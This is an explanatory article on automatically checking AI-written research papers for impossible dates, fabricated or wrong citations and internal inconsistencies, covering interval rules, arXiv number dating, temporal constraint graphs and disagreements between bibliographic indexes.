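# Checking AI-written research by its dates and internal consistency

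## What do these checks test, and what can they prove?

AI systems now write research papers, literature reviews and technical reports, and some of these contain statements that cannot be true. A report may cite a paper that did not yet exist, credit a study to people who had no part in it, or give a total that does not match the figures beside it. Simple rules can catch many such errors without anyone having to judge the quality of the research. A checker applies these rules and flags possible errors. It can be a program, a language model (an AI system that produces text) or a combination of the two.

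Checkers are needed because plausible papers have become easier to write. Writing one used to take expertise and a good deal of time, which kept out some unreliable work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that AI has removed much of the effort of writing papers without making them comparably easier to verify.

The paragraph below is invented, in the style of an AI-written manuscript, and it contains three faults.

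> We completed this study of 120 AI-written reports in March 2026. Osei (September 2026) found that errors in such reports are common. Harlan and Voss (2021), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, showed that logical rules can expose them. We found faults in 77 reports. Table 1 sorts these by main fault: 31 in references, 22 in dates and 14 in arithmetic.

The citation of Osei fails a date check, which compares events that must happen in a fixed order. Nobody can report the findings of a paper six months before it exists. A date conflict is a set of stated dates that cannot all be true, given the order of events. Real conflicts can be less obvious. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrected one from an earlier version of the study. The earlier version described a collection of 50 survey papers as covering 16 months, from September 2024 to January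 2026. Those papers were actually submitted between 8 September 2025 and 20 January 2026, about four and a half months.

The citation of Harlan and Voss fails a metadata check, which compares a reference with the published record. The title is real, but the paper is by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023).

The count of 77 fails an internal-consistency check because the figures in Table 1 add up to 67. Such a check compares a document only with itself. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool with 23 checks, many of which are of this kind. These look for totals that do not match their components, percentages that do not sum to 100, sample sizes that change between sections without explanation, and abstracts that contradict the body of the paper.

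### Existence and support

A reference is a bibliography entry for a cited work. Its metadata identify the work by authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference) and any identifiers. An identifier is a code for one publication, such as a DOI (digital object identifier) or the number the preprint server arXiv gives each manuscript. A bibliographic index is a searchable database of publication records. Crossref, for example, holds metadata for works whose publishers register DOIs through it, while OpenAlex also covers works without a Crossref DOI, and DBLP specialises in computer science.

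An existence check tests whether a cited publication exists as described. Fabricated references fail it. Some are entirely invented, but others are chimeric, meaning that they combine details of real publications with false ones. İlter found a chimeric reference to a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine. Its arXiv number was correct, so a lookup of the number alone would have confirmed it, but the list of authors was invented and the words "with GPT-4" had been added to the title.

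A metadata error is milder, because the publication exists and the reference gets a detail of it wrong. The invented citation of Harlan and Voss is a borderline case, since its title leads to a real paper but nothing else in it is right. Researchers classify such cases differently. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated, the usual word for content that an AI system has made up, if no corresponding paper turns up or if a similar paper turns up but at least two key details do not match. Harlan and Voss would probably count under this definition. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) requires details that are verifiably fabricated, and does not count a reference that merely leaves out its authors or venue. The choice affects the totals, and it can also change which checker ranks first. This happened in *HALLMARK* when Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) changed how they scored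 references to real works with wrong details.

A reference can also be correct in every detail but fail to support the statement it is cited for. The standard example is a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which later authors widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. A support check looks for this fault by comparing the claim with the content of the source. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) class it as a major error if the source is unrelated to the topic, covers the topic but not the claim, contains different figures, or reaches the opposite conclusion. They class it as a minor error if the source supports part of the claim and the author has stretched it. Human authors made such errors long before language models existed. Samsonau cites a review of 15 studies of medical research that put the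 rate of quotation errors at 14.5%, and *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 25.4%.

Support checks are much harder to automate than existence checks because they need the text of the source and something that can read it. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, could find an open full-text copy for only 57.6% of references. Their tool located the relevant passage 98% of the time when it searched abstracts, but 68% of the time when it searched complete papers. In a test on eight manuscripts, 71% of its final verdicts were right. For this reason, Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, advise examiners of student dissertations to run existence and metadata checks on the whole bibliography and support checks only on a sample of citations, starting with those behind the central claims.

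### Refuting and confirming

Fluri and colleagues worked out the logic of consistency checks for AI systems whose answers nobody can verify directly. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament otherwise. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. We can establish this without knowing how good the team is or waiting for the result, but the check does not show which forecast is wrong.

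In general terms, a rule links a relation P among questions to a relation Q among their true answers. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, a consistent model satisfies

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for every set of questions. One counterexample is enough to prove the model inconsistent. Proving that it is consistent would mean covering every set of questions, which is impractical for most rules.

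The same holds for the invented paragraph, where the numbers 31, 22, 14 and 77 conflict. Any three of them could be true together, but not all four, so the error could be in any one. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) calls such a group a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that the claims conflict as a whole but removing any one of them ends the conflict. The paper also shows why comparing claims two at a time is not enough, since every pair in a set can be compatible while the whole set is impossible.

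The conflict among the four numbers depends on the unstated assumption that Table 1 covers every report. If it left out ten reports with some other main fault, all four numbers would be correct and only the table would be incomplete. The date conflict also depends on an assumption, that Osei's findings first became available in September 2026. So a contradiction proves that something is false only if the assumption behind it holds, and a checker that relies on a bad assumption will produce confident false alarms.

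Metadata checks are even weaker proof, because they compare a reference against a database that has its own errors and gaps. İlter found two references with codes that the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, displays as DOIs but that nobody has registered, so every lookup fails through no fault of the citing authors. A missing record proves even less than a mismatched one, since indexes often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports. İlter therefore separates "not found", where every search ran without a match, from "not checked", where at least one search failed or the entry had too little text to search. Neither result alone shows that a work does not exist.

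Passing the checks proves very little. Someone could correct the total in the invented paragraph to 67, restore the real authors and year of the consistency paper, and replace Osei with a genuine earlier study. The paragraph would then pass all three kinds of check, even if the 120 reports had never existed. Language models also repeat some errors each time someone asks the same question, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that four main types of error detector perform much worse on these errors.

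Failing to confirm a claim also doesn't refute it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a checker that tries to trace each number in an AI-written paper to the experiment that produced it. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers in the test, and the annotators could still trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another. Treating every uncertified number as false would have rejected more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

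### What makes a check cheap

These checks are worth running even though a pass proves little, because they take much less time and money than the alternatives. The tool *CheckIfExist* (2026) looks up a single reference within seconds. For a long bibliography, it waits 800 milliseconds between references to respect the databases' limits, which adds about 40 seconds for 50 references. Support checks take more time and money, but still not much. The system that He and colleagues built for checking claims against their sources costs 1.1 to 1.2 US cents per citation, or about 60 cents for 50 citations. Most of that pays for feeding the full text of the source to a language model. Samsonau's tool runs on the researcher's own computer and takes up to 30 minutes on a first pass through a paper with 50 references, with support checks taking most of that time.

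These checks also save effort by reducing the need for an expert or a correct answer prepared in advance. Software engineers call a means of deciding whether a program's output is right a test oracle. Many systems have no oracle that is easy to use, and *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that the only way to know whether their output is right is to do the work again. An internal-consistency check avoids this, since a checker can find the fault in Table 1 by addition, without knowing how many reports were really faulty. A metadata check does need a correct answer, but publishers and index-keepers have already supplied it. Only the support check requires a judgement about meaning, so it is the least certain to save effort.

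Replication, which means doing the study again, takes much more work than these checks. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* draws on an earlier project that allowed up to 40 working hours for each attempt to reproduce an AI study. Laboratory studies take more work to replicate. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that a project to replicate experiments from 50 cancer biology papers involved 48 outside laboratories and service providers, and that its organisers had to replace three papers because replication was not feasible.

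Expert review falls in between. In a test reported in *FactReview* (2026), graduate students with reviewing experience took an average of 95.6 minutes per paper without AI assistance. According to Ma, fully checking a paper's validity involves finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. Each new reader has to repeat this work. Unsurprisingly, citations get little of a reviewer's attention. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) quotes one reviewer as saying, "I don't have time to review every reference paper."

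These comparisons leave out the substantial human time needed to examine flags, though. For *GhostCite* (2026), researchers spent about a month reviewing by hand 2,530 citations that their software had flagged. They found that 1,301 (51.4%) were valid, 739 (29.2%) were invalid, and the other 490 pointed to non-academic sources. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag is also an accusation against a named author, so skipping the review to save money would be unfair. They concluded that "cheap inference does not make deployment cheap" after finding that small language models, the least expensive to run, flagged nearly everything.

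### Four measures of error

How much review a checker creates depends on its mistakes, and there are two kinds: it can miss a faulty item or flag a correct one. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran CheckIfExist on 104 references that they had already verified by hand, with these results:

| | Faulty references | Correct references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
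| Flagged | 31 | 34 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 37 | 39 |
| Total | 33 | 71 | 104 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, here 31 of 33, or 94%. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags, here 34 of 71, or 48%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 31 of 65, which is coincidentally also 48%. The false positive rate matters to authors whose references are correct, while precision matters to the human reviewer who checks the flags. Here the reviewer would find a real fault in a little less than half of the flagged items, despite the high detection rate.

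The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty, here 33 of 104, or 32%. Kim and colleagues compare checkers mainly by detection rate and false positive rate because neither depends on the base rate. Precision does, and would be far lower in a collection like İlter's, where 13 of 9,012 references were fabricated.

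## How can dates show that a statement or citation is wrong?

In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla used dates to show that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery, without needing to know who had forged it. The document was supposedly a decree in which Constantine, a Roman emperor of the early fourth century, gave the pope authority over Rome and the western empire. Valla pointed out that it contained words and places more recent than its supposed date. It calls Roman officials "satraps", a title that Romans of the period did not use for them. It also lists Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, although later in the text Constantine only announces a plan to build a new city there.

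### Earliest and latest dates

A checker can apply the same reasoning to a research report. It needs rough dates for two events and a rule about which must come first. Each event gets an earliest and a latest possible date. "March 2026" means some day from 1 to 31 March 2026, and "2025" means any day of that year. A past event with no stated date could have happened at any time up to today. If event A must not come after event B, the dates conflict when

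earliest(A) > latest(B).

This test places A as early and B as late as the wording allows. If A still comes after B, the statement is wrong whatever the exact dates were. In the invented paragraph about AI-written reports, Osei's paper appeared on 1 September 2026 at the earliest, and the authors finished their study on 31 March 2026 at the latest, so the dates conflict by five months. If the paragraph had said only "2026" both times, the two intervals would have been identical and the checker would have found nothing. The test can therefore miss errors when dates are vague, but vague dates don't make it flag a correct statement.

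The simplest use of the rule is to compare a publication year with today's date. Kim and colleagues do this in a screening step before any database search, and they test it on references whose year they have set five years ahead. This step also flags anything dated before 1900, but only as a rule of thumb, since many genuine works are older.

The next rule is that a cited work must not be later than the work that cites it. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) applied a version of this rule to references that a language model suggested for 1,000 existing papers, published between 1999 and 2021. They labelled a suggestion a "future reference" if its year was later than the paper's. Because they compared only years, a work from December 2012 would pass as a reference for a paper from January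 2012. A future reference was not necessarily a mistake, since they had asked the model for relevant works without requiring earlier ones. It would be a date conflict only if it appeared in the paper's own bibliography.

A third rule is that nobody without early access can run an experiment on an AI model before its release. If a paper does not say when the experiment took place, a checker has to use the publication date instead, which makes the test much weaker. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured the time between a model's release and the online publication of research evaluating it, for 1,845 publications. The median was 474 days, and three-quarters of the gaps were at least 284 days. So if all these papers had given a publication date nine months too early, about three-quarters would still have passed the check. The rule works best on papers about very new models, because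 a smaller error is enough to put the publication date before the release.

### Dates inside arXiv numbers

Some identifiers contain a date that a checker can read without looking anything up. Since April 2007, the first four digits of an arXiv number have given the year and month, so 1207.0631 is from July 2012. Older numbers put the subject first, as in math/0504586, which is from April 2005.

Suppose a paper submitted in March 2026 cites an arXiv preprint whose number begins with 2609, the prefix for September 2026. This is better evidence that the citation is wrong than a late publication year would be. Researchers often share a manuscript before they publish it, so others may cite its findings early, but nobody can copy a number that arXiv has not yet issued. The remaining innocent explanation is that the authors updated the bibliography after the submission date.

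Some arXiv numbers are impossible whatever the date of the citing paper. No number can begin with 2613, because the third and fourth digits give the month. The part after the point had four digits until the end of 2014 and has had five since, so 1207.06312, which would date from July 2012, cannot be genuine either. A number that passes these tests can still belong to a different paper, and only looking it up would show this.

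The month in the number can be slightly later than the month of submission. For instance, papers submitted after 4 p.m. on 28 December 2007 received numbers beginning with 0801, for January 2008. A checker that uses the number to date a submission should therefore allow for the paper having been submitted a few days before the month began.

### Conflicts that no pair of dates shows

Like the four numbers in the invented paragraph, dates can conflict as a set even when every pair is compatible. Suppose that a paper contains or implies these four statements:

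- The experiment started no earlier than the release of the model it tested.
- The experiment lasted six months.
- The authors submitted the paper after the experiment ended.
- They submitted it four months after the model's release.

These statements cannot all be true, because the experiment could not have ended until six months after the release, and the journal had received the paper two months before that. Any three of them could be true together. Without the first statement, for example, the experiment could have started two months before the release.

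A checker can find this conflict by using the known dates to work out the earliest each event could have happened. If the release was on 10 January 2026, the experiment could not have started before 10 January or ended before 10 July. The submission could not have come before the experiment ended, but its stated date is 10 May.

This works for a single chain of events. A long report may contain dozens of events, with minimum and maximum gaps between them, and a checker needs a method that covers every possible chain. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, describe one. It writes each statement as a limit on the difference between two times. Let R be the release, S the start of the experiment, E its end and P the submission of the paper, all measured in months. The four statements then become:

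| Statement | Inequality |
|---|---|
| The experiment started no earlier than the release | R − S ≤ 0 |
| It lasted at least six months | S − E ≤ −6 |
| Submission came no earlier than the end | E − P ≤ 0 |
| Submission came at most four months after the release | P − R ≤ 4 |

When we add the four inequalities, the left-hand sides cancel to 0 and the right-hand sides add up to −2. Together, the statements imply that 0 ≤ −2, which is false.

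To find such sums automatically, the method turns the inequalities into a graph in which each event is a point. For each inequality Y − X ≤ c, the program draws an arrow from X to Y and labels it c. Here the arrows run from R to P (4), P to E (0), E to S (−6) and S back to R (0). They form a cycle, a route that returns to its starting point, and their labels add up to −2.

Dechter and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to earlier researchers, that a set of such constraints is consistent if and only if its graph has no negative cycle. One direction follows from the addition above, since a negative cycle implies that zero is less than or equal to a negative number. For the other direction, they show how to construct valid dates when there is no negative cycle. The program adds a fixed starting time, such as 1 January 2000, to the graph as its own point. It then finds the shortest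 route from that point to each event, meaning the route whose labels have the smallest total. These totals satisfy every constraint, so they give a possible timeline.

The graph can also handle calendar dates, because a date is a distance from the fixed starting time. The rule for two events is then a special case. Its cycle runs from the starting time to B, then to A, and back to the starting time, and the labels add up to latest(B) − earliest(A). That total is negative exactly when A's earliest date is later than B's latest.

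The same calculation narrows down the dates of all the other events. The shortest route from the starting time to an event gives the latest date it could have happened, and the shortest route back gives the earliest. If the paper about the experiment had given no submission date, the program would have calculated that the paper could not have been submitted before 10 July. A human reviewer could then compare that with the date on the journal's website.

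### What the method costs

The Floyd–Warshall algorithm is a standard way to find the shortest route between every pair of points. For each pair, it checks whether going through a third point would be shorter than the best route found so far, and it repeats this for every possible third point. This takes about n³ steps for a graph with n points. At the end, any point with a negative distance to itself lies on a negative cycle.

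This takes little computation for a research report. Fifty references, ten events in the authors' own work and the starting time make 61 points, which require about 227,000 steps. An ordinary laptop completes them in well under a second. Doubling the number of points multiplies the work by eight. If the program also records the arrows that make up each route, it can show a reviewer exactly which statements conflict.

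Checking takes much more work when a statement allows separate alternatives. Dechter and colleagues give the example of two men travelling to work. John takes 30 to 40 minutes by car or at least 60 by bus, and Fred takes 20 to 30 minutes by car or 40 to 50 in a carpool. John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrives at work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrives 10 to 20 minutes after Fred has left home. These times rule out John taking the bus and Fred the carpool. On the bus, John would arrive at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred could not have left home before 7:50. The carpool would then get Fred to work at 8:30 at the earliest, after the 8:10 limit. The other three combinations are possible, and the straightforward way to find this out is to test all four separately.

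Dates in research reports can also have alternative readings. For example, 03/04/2026 means 4 March to an American reader and 3 April to a British one. If each date could follow either convention, ten such dates give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. Finding a combination without conflicts is NP-hard in general, even with only two alternatives per statement, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Dechter and colleagues reduce the work in practice by abandoning a combination as soon as part of it produces a conflict.

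A simpler way to handle ambiguous dates is to assume that a report uses one date convention throughout, which leaves two combinations to check however many dates there are. A checker can also treat 03/04/2026 as a single interval from 4 March to 3 April. This keeps the calculation fast and cannot create a conflict, although it may hide one.

### A date filter in a novelty checker

Date rules can also expose mistakes by other checkers. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) presents a program that judges whether the theorems in a mathematical paper are new. It translates each theorem into Lean, a language in which computers can verify proofs, and tests whether Lean's automatic methods can prove it straight away. If they cannot, the program searches for the theorem in Lean's main library and then in two indexes with a combined total of about 17 million published statements. A language model compares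 the theorem with each promising candidate from the indexes, and if it judges the two equivalent, the program reports that the theorem is already known.

One of the test papers was from July 2012. The program declared the paper's theorem already known because the language model had found it equivalent to a theorem in a 2018 work. The two theorems may be equivalent, but a 2012 paper cannot duplicate a work from 2018. Equivalence doesn't show which result came first, so only the dates can settle that.

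Porto then added a filter that discards any candidate dated after the paper being checked. The filter removed three candidates for the 2012 paper, and the verdict changed from "known" to "new".

The new verdict was also wrong. Porto had chosen the 2012 paper because it had been withdrawn from arXiv as a duplicate of earlier work, so the program's first answer had been correct, but for an impossible reason. The filter correctly removed the bad evidence, but the program could not find the right evidence because its indexes did not contain the original result. Porto searched both indexes for 12 earlier works named in withdrawal notices and found none of them in either.

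The filter takes an arXiv paper's date from its arXiv number and any other work's publication year from the index. It keeps undated candidates and counts them separately. If the paper being checked has no readable date, the filter does not run. A missing date therefore never removes a candidate, just as an undated event never causes a conflict under the interval rule.

Dates taken from arXiv numbers are precise only to the month, which is enough to separate 2012 from 2018 but not to show which of two papers came first if they appeared days apart. Porto gives an example. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the help of a language model, and families of related counterexamples were circulating within days. Porto suggests using the full submission dates, which arXiv also supplies.

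### Getting dates out of a text

All of these rules need a list of dated events, which a person or program has to extract from the document. They have to find each date, convert it to an interval and decide which event it belongs to.

Ordinary software can parse references in a fixed format. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked language models to list each reference's title, authors, venue and year in separate fields. They could then extract the year with hand-written rules and regular expressions (search patterns for text such as "four digits in brackets"). Their program marked references as unresolved when it could not parse them.

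Free-form references are less predictable. Mobini and colleagues did not specify a format, so they used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to copy the year and other details of each reference into a table. The model extracted a year for all but 22 of 39,986 references, though this count does not measure how many years it copied correctly. They then compared the years using a fixed rule rather than a language model.

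Sentences are harder still to check. In the invented paragraph, a search pattern can easily find "March 2026" in "We completed this study of 120 AI-written reports in March 2026," but a program that looks only for dates cannot tell what was completed then. If the authors finished writing the paper in March, they could not have cited work from September. But if they had only finished collecting their data, they could have written the paper in October and cited Osei. A language model or a person has to decide which reading is right, and a wrong choice can flag a correct citation as an error.

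Relative dates also need interpretation. For "six months after the release", the checker must identify the release before adding the six months to the graph as a gap between two events. "About six months" needs a range, such as five to seven months. If the range is too narrow, the checker will flag rounded numbers as errors.

Most rules about the order of events are the same for every paper, so a programmer can write them once, and they rarely need a language model. Releases come before use, experiments end before authors report their results, and cited works come before the works that cite them. The language model then only has to label each event with a type, such as release, experiment or submission. It can also copy out the words that contain each date so the program can confirm that they appear in the document.

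The program should also do the final comparison, because it can get today's date from the computer's clock. The date a language model gives may be a year or more behind.

### How common are date conflicts?

No study seems to have measured the share of AI-written papers or AI-generated references that contain impossible dates. The closest is by Mobini and colleagues, who labelled every suggested reference dated later than the paper it was suggested for. They plot the gaps between the years but do not state what percentage of references came later.

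They also looked for signs that the model, GPT-5.5, was checking dates unprompted. A second run of GPT-5.5 rated how clearly the model's short summaries of its reasoning showed a check that references were not too late. At low reasoning effort, 96.3% of runs showed no such check, including runs that produced no summary. Signs of checking were more common at high effort. The researchers did not test whether runs with signs of checking produced fewer late references.

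Other evidence suggests that future dates are rare among the fabricated references that reach print. Kim and colleagues sorted 72 fabricated or faulty references from earlier investigations of published papers and put none in their future-date category. Fifteen had more than one fault, and the researchers filed those under the fault that was hardest to detect. A future date is among the easiest to detect, so a few of the fifteen could also have had one. Drafts may also contain more future dates than published papers do, because authors and reviewers can easily notice them.

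Language models can also invent references with dates in the range they were given. Zhao and colleagues asked four older models for references from a particular range of years, without letting them search for sources. Depending on the model, only 0.1% to 2.6% of the references fell outside the range, and even those dates were not impossible. But restricting the years reduced the share of references that the researchers could match to a real publication, from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the references, including the invented ones, would have passed a date check.

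*GhostCite* found a similar problem when it tested 13 language models. The share of generated citations that were fabricated rose from 27.61% for works dated 2000 to 98.75% for works dated 2025. Since 2025 was a possible publication year, the date alone would not show that a citation was fabricated.

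## When is a date that looks impossible correct?

Karl Popper's *Logik der Forschung* went on sale in Vienna in the autumn of 1934 with the year 1935 on its title page. The English translation, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, followed in 1959. If a paper cited the book in December 1934, the citation would be correct but would break the date rules, whether the book was dated 1935 from its title page or 1959 from a database that lists only the translation.

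In such cases the checker has usually dated the wrong event. Authors can cite a work as soon as they can read it in some form, and its official publication year may come later. Here is an invented but ordinary history of one journal article:

| Date | Event | Resulting year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2023 | The authors post a preprint | 2023 |
| 9 December 2024 | The journal publishes the article online | 2024 |
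| 15 February 2025 | The article appears in a printed issue | 2025 |

Another group might cite the preprint in a paper published in June 2024. If an index has merged the preprint with the journal article and kept only the year of the journal issue, the June 2024 paper will seem to cite a work from 2025.

The interval rule still holds here, but the checker has applied it to the wrong interval. The date of the printed issue is only the latest date on which the article could have become available. A checker that reads "2025" as "some day in 2025" sets the earliest date at 1 January 2025, which is more than 13 months too late. It should use the date of the first version that anyone could read.

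A checker should date a citing paper by its last version, because authors can add references when they revise. On arXiv, a paper keeps its original number through every revision. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) has an arXiv number from October 2025, but its revised text analyses the 2026 release of OpenAlex. A checker that dated the text by that number would conclude that the paper used data that did not yet exist. arXiv shows the date of each version, so the checker can look up the date of the one it is reading.

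Other exceptions involve longer gaps:

- **Forthcoming works.** Authors sometimes cite a manuscript that a colleague has sent them, and an index later supplies the year in which it finally came out.
- **Posthumous publication.** Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated the *Blue Book* to his students in 1933–34, and typed copies circulated among philosophers for decades. It reached print in 1958, seven years after his death, so a paper from the 1940s could properly cite it.
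- **Later editions.** Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* came out in 1962 and had a fiftieth-anniversary edition in 2012. If a checker matches a 1975 citation of the book to the anniversary edition, the citation will look 37 years too early.

### How often indexes disagree about the year

Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared records for 5,936,235 recent articles and reviews that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science, an older commercial index. The two indexes gave different publication years for 480,884 of them (8.1%). About 94% of these differences were exactly one year, and Web of Science usually had the later year.

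The researchers then looked up a sample of 394 mismatched articles on the journals' websites. Both years were usually right. OpenAlex tended to record when an article first appeared online, and Web of Science tended to record the year of the issue, although neither did so consistently. Real errors were rare and mostly occurred when the two years were further apart. The researchers could find no source for the OpenAlex year for half of the 20 sampled articles that OpenAlex dated two or three years later than Web of Science. Their method could not detect errors that both indexes shared.

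The same data show that a real article can have a publication year in the future. The data came from a February 2024 copy of OpenAlex, but the latest publication year among the matched articles was 2025. The journal may have assigned the article to an issue a year ahead, or the record may be wrong. Either way, the article was real, since both indexes listed it under the same DOI. The earliest OpenAlex year was 1915, which must be a mistake or refer to something other than the article, because Web of Science dated every article in the comparison to 1998 or later.

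Indexes can also attach a citation to the wrong article. If that article is newer than the citing paper, the index will show a backward citation that isn't in the paper itself. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) examines misattributed citations using counts from Crossref, two other indexes and the journals' own websites. The counts for the journal *BMC Public Health* suggest that the problem may go back to 2011.

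### Studies of backward citations

*Citing is earlier than Cited?* (Li, 2020) describes three cases, found while searching Web of Science, in which an article cites a work with a later publication date. The best-known of the cited works is the 1991 paper in which Linda Buck and Richard Axel identified a large family of genes for smell receptors. According to the index, a 1990 article on the biotechnology of beta-adrenergic receptors cites it. In the other two cases, a 1978 article cites a 1979 paper and a 1954 article cites one from 1955.

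Li suggests three explanations. The citing and cited authors may have known each other or met at a conference, a reviewer may have recommended their own forthcoming paper, or the citing authors may have read an article online and then given its official publication date. The last explanation cannot account for Li's own examples, because journals were not putting articles online ahead of print in 1954, 1978 or 1990. Alternatively, the citing article may have come out later than its official year, or the index may have one of the years wrong. Li did not trace any of the three cases to its cause. The letter also does not report how many citations Li looked at, so it does not show how common such cases are.

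A more systematic audit also left its cases unresolved. In *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories*, Papa (2026) examined one researcher's Google Scholar profile, which held 595 publications after duplicates were merged. The audit looked for problems such as citations counted in a year before the cited work's recorded publication, and found 38 possible conflicts.

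Papa treats the 38 as flags, not errors. Several may concern the same publication, so they affect at most 38 of the 595, or 6.4%. Online publication before the printed issue could explain some of them, but settling any case would require checking the original publication. Papa therefore left the stored data unchanged, which was sensible because automatically "correcting" early citations would have deleted any that were genuine. The audit covers a single profile, so the 6.4% may not apply to other researchers.

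### The reference to GPT-4.5

Getting the citing paper's date wrong can also produce a false conflict. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that gives researchers feedback on their drafts and, among other checks, searches the web for each reference. One test paper, on using language models to design proteins, came from Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems to be the main authors. The test paper's bibliography listed OpenAI's announcement "Introducing GPT-4.5" with the year 2024.

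PaperDoctor searched for the announcement and correctly found that OpenAI had released the model on 27 February 2025, the date given in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). But Lin and colleagues then state that the manuscript "appeared in late 2024" and that the cited date is therefore "chronologically impossible". They present the case as a fabricated future date.

The conference timetable points to a later date for the manuscript. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) lists a submission deadline of 15 September 2025, decisions on 5 October and the event on 22 October. Agents4Science also told authors there would be one round of submissions and no revision stage, so the text the reviewers read was finished by 15 September at the latest.

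The reference could hardly have been written before 27 February 2025, because it gives the exact title of OpenAI's announcement and, like the announcement, describes the model as a research preview. An earlier draft of the paper may have existed in 2024, but it would not have contained this reference.

The verdict depends entirely on which date the checker uses for the manuscript:

| Assumed latest date of the manuscript | Earliest date of the announcement | Result |
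|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 27 February 2025 | Conflict |
| 15 September 2025 | 27 February 2025 | No conflict |

With the correct date, the only fault left is a metadata error: the reference should have said 2025 instead of 2024. PaperDoctor was right to flag it, but the explanation was wrong. Lin and colleagues give no source for the date of late 2024. The difference matters because "chronologically impossible" suggests that the manuscript cites an invented source, when it only needed one digit corrected.

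Checking the order of events could not have revealed the real fault, because a 2025 paper may cite a work from 2024. A wrong year breaks the order rule only if it is later than the citing paper. PaperDoctor found the error by looking up the release date. A search for the title alone would probably have missed it, because the reference matches a real page. The conference organisers ran a check of this kind, which Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. It searched the web for each reference and flagged those with no match.

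### Lists that should include later work

The rule that a cited work must predate the work that cites it does not apply to lists of relevant reading, such as the suggestions that Mobini and colleagues collected from GPT-5.5. A useful list for a 1999 experiment might include a failed replication from 2010 or a better method from 2015, and a checker that removed them would make the list worse.

In a list of works that cite the 1999 paper, every entry should be dated after 1999, apart from exceptions like those Li found.

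A 2026 AI-written report about a 2012 paper may describe the paper's sources and then cite a critique from 2018. The critique has to predate the report, but not the paper. A checker that uses 2012 as the cutoff for every reference will wrongly flag the critique, so it must first establish whether the paper or the report is citing each source.

### What a checker should record

A bare year is too little information for a reliable verdict. For each date, a checker should record which event it refers to, where it came from and which version of the document it belongs to. For the GPT-4.5 reference, the record could look like this:

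| | Cited work | Citing manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Public announcement | Submission to the conference |
| Date | 27 February 2025 | By 15 September 2025 |
| Source | OpenAI's website | Conference timetable |
| Version | Original announcement | Text sent to reviewers |

If someone had entered "late 2024" as the manuscript's date, the source field would have been empty, and a reviewer could have seen that the verdict depended on an unsupported date.

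Where only years are available, a checker can allow a difference of one year. Suppose an author takes every publication year from Web of Science and the checker compares them with OpenAlex. Based on figures from Mongeon and colleagues, a checker that requires an exact match will flag 8.1% of the references, or about four in a bibliography of 50. With a tolerance of one year, it will flag 0.5%, or about one reference in every four such bibliographies. These estimates apply to recent journal articles, and books with several editions would probably be flagged more often.

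The same tolerance would clear all three of Li's backward citations and the June 2024 paper that seemed to cite a 2025 work. It would not clear Popper's translation or the anniversary edition of Kuhn.

Allowing a difference of one year also lets through real errors of a year or less, such as the wrong year for GPT-4.5. With full dates, a tolerance of twelve months would also let through the invented paragraph about AI-written reports, in which a study finished in March 2026 cites findings from September 2026. This matters most for papers about new AI models, where the only error may be one of a few months.

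A one-sided tolerance would miss fewer errors than a two-sided one. In most of the mismatches, the Web of Science year was exactly one later than the OpenAlex year, so a checker that uses OpenAlex could accept a reference dated one year later than the OpenAlex record, but not one dated a year earlier. In the same comparison, it would flag about 1.5% of references. It would also catch the GPT-4.5 error, because 2024 is earlier than the recorded 2025. However, it would wrongly flag a reference that gives a preprint's year if the index lists only the journal version.

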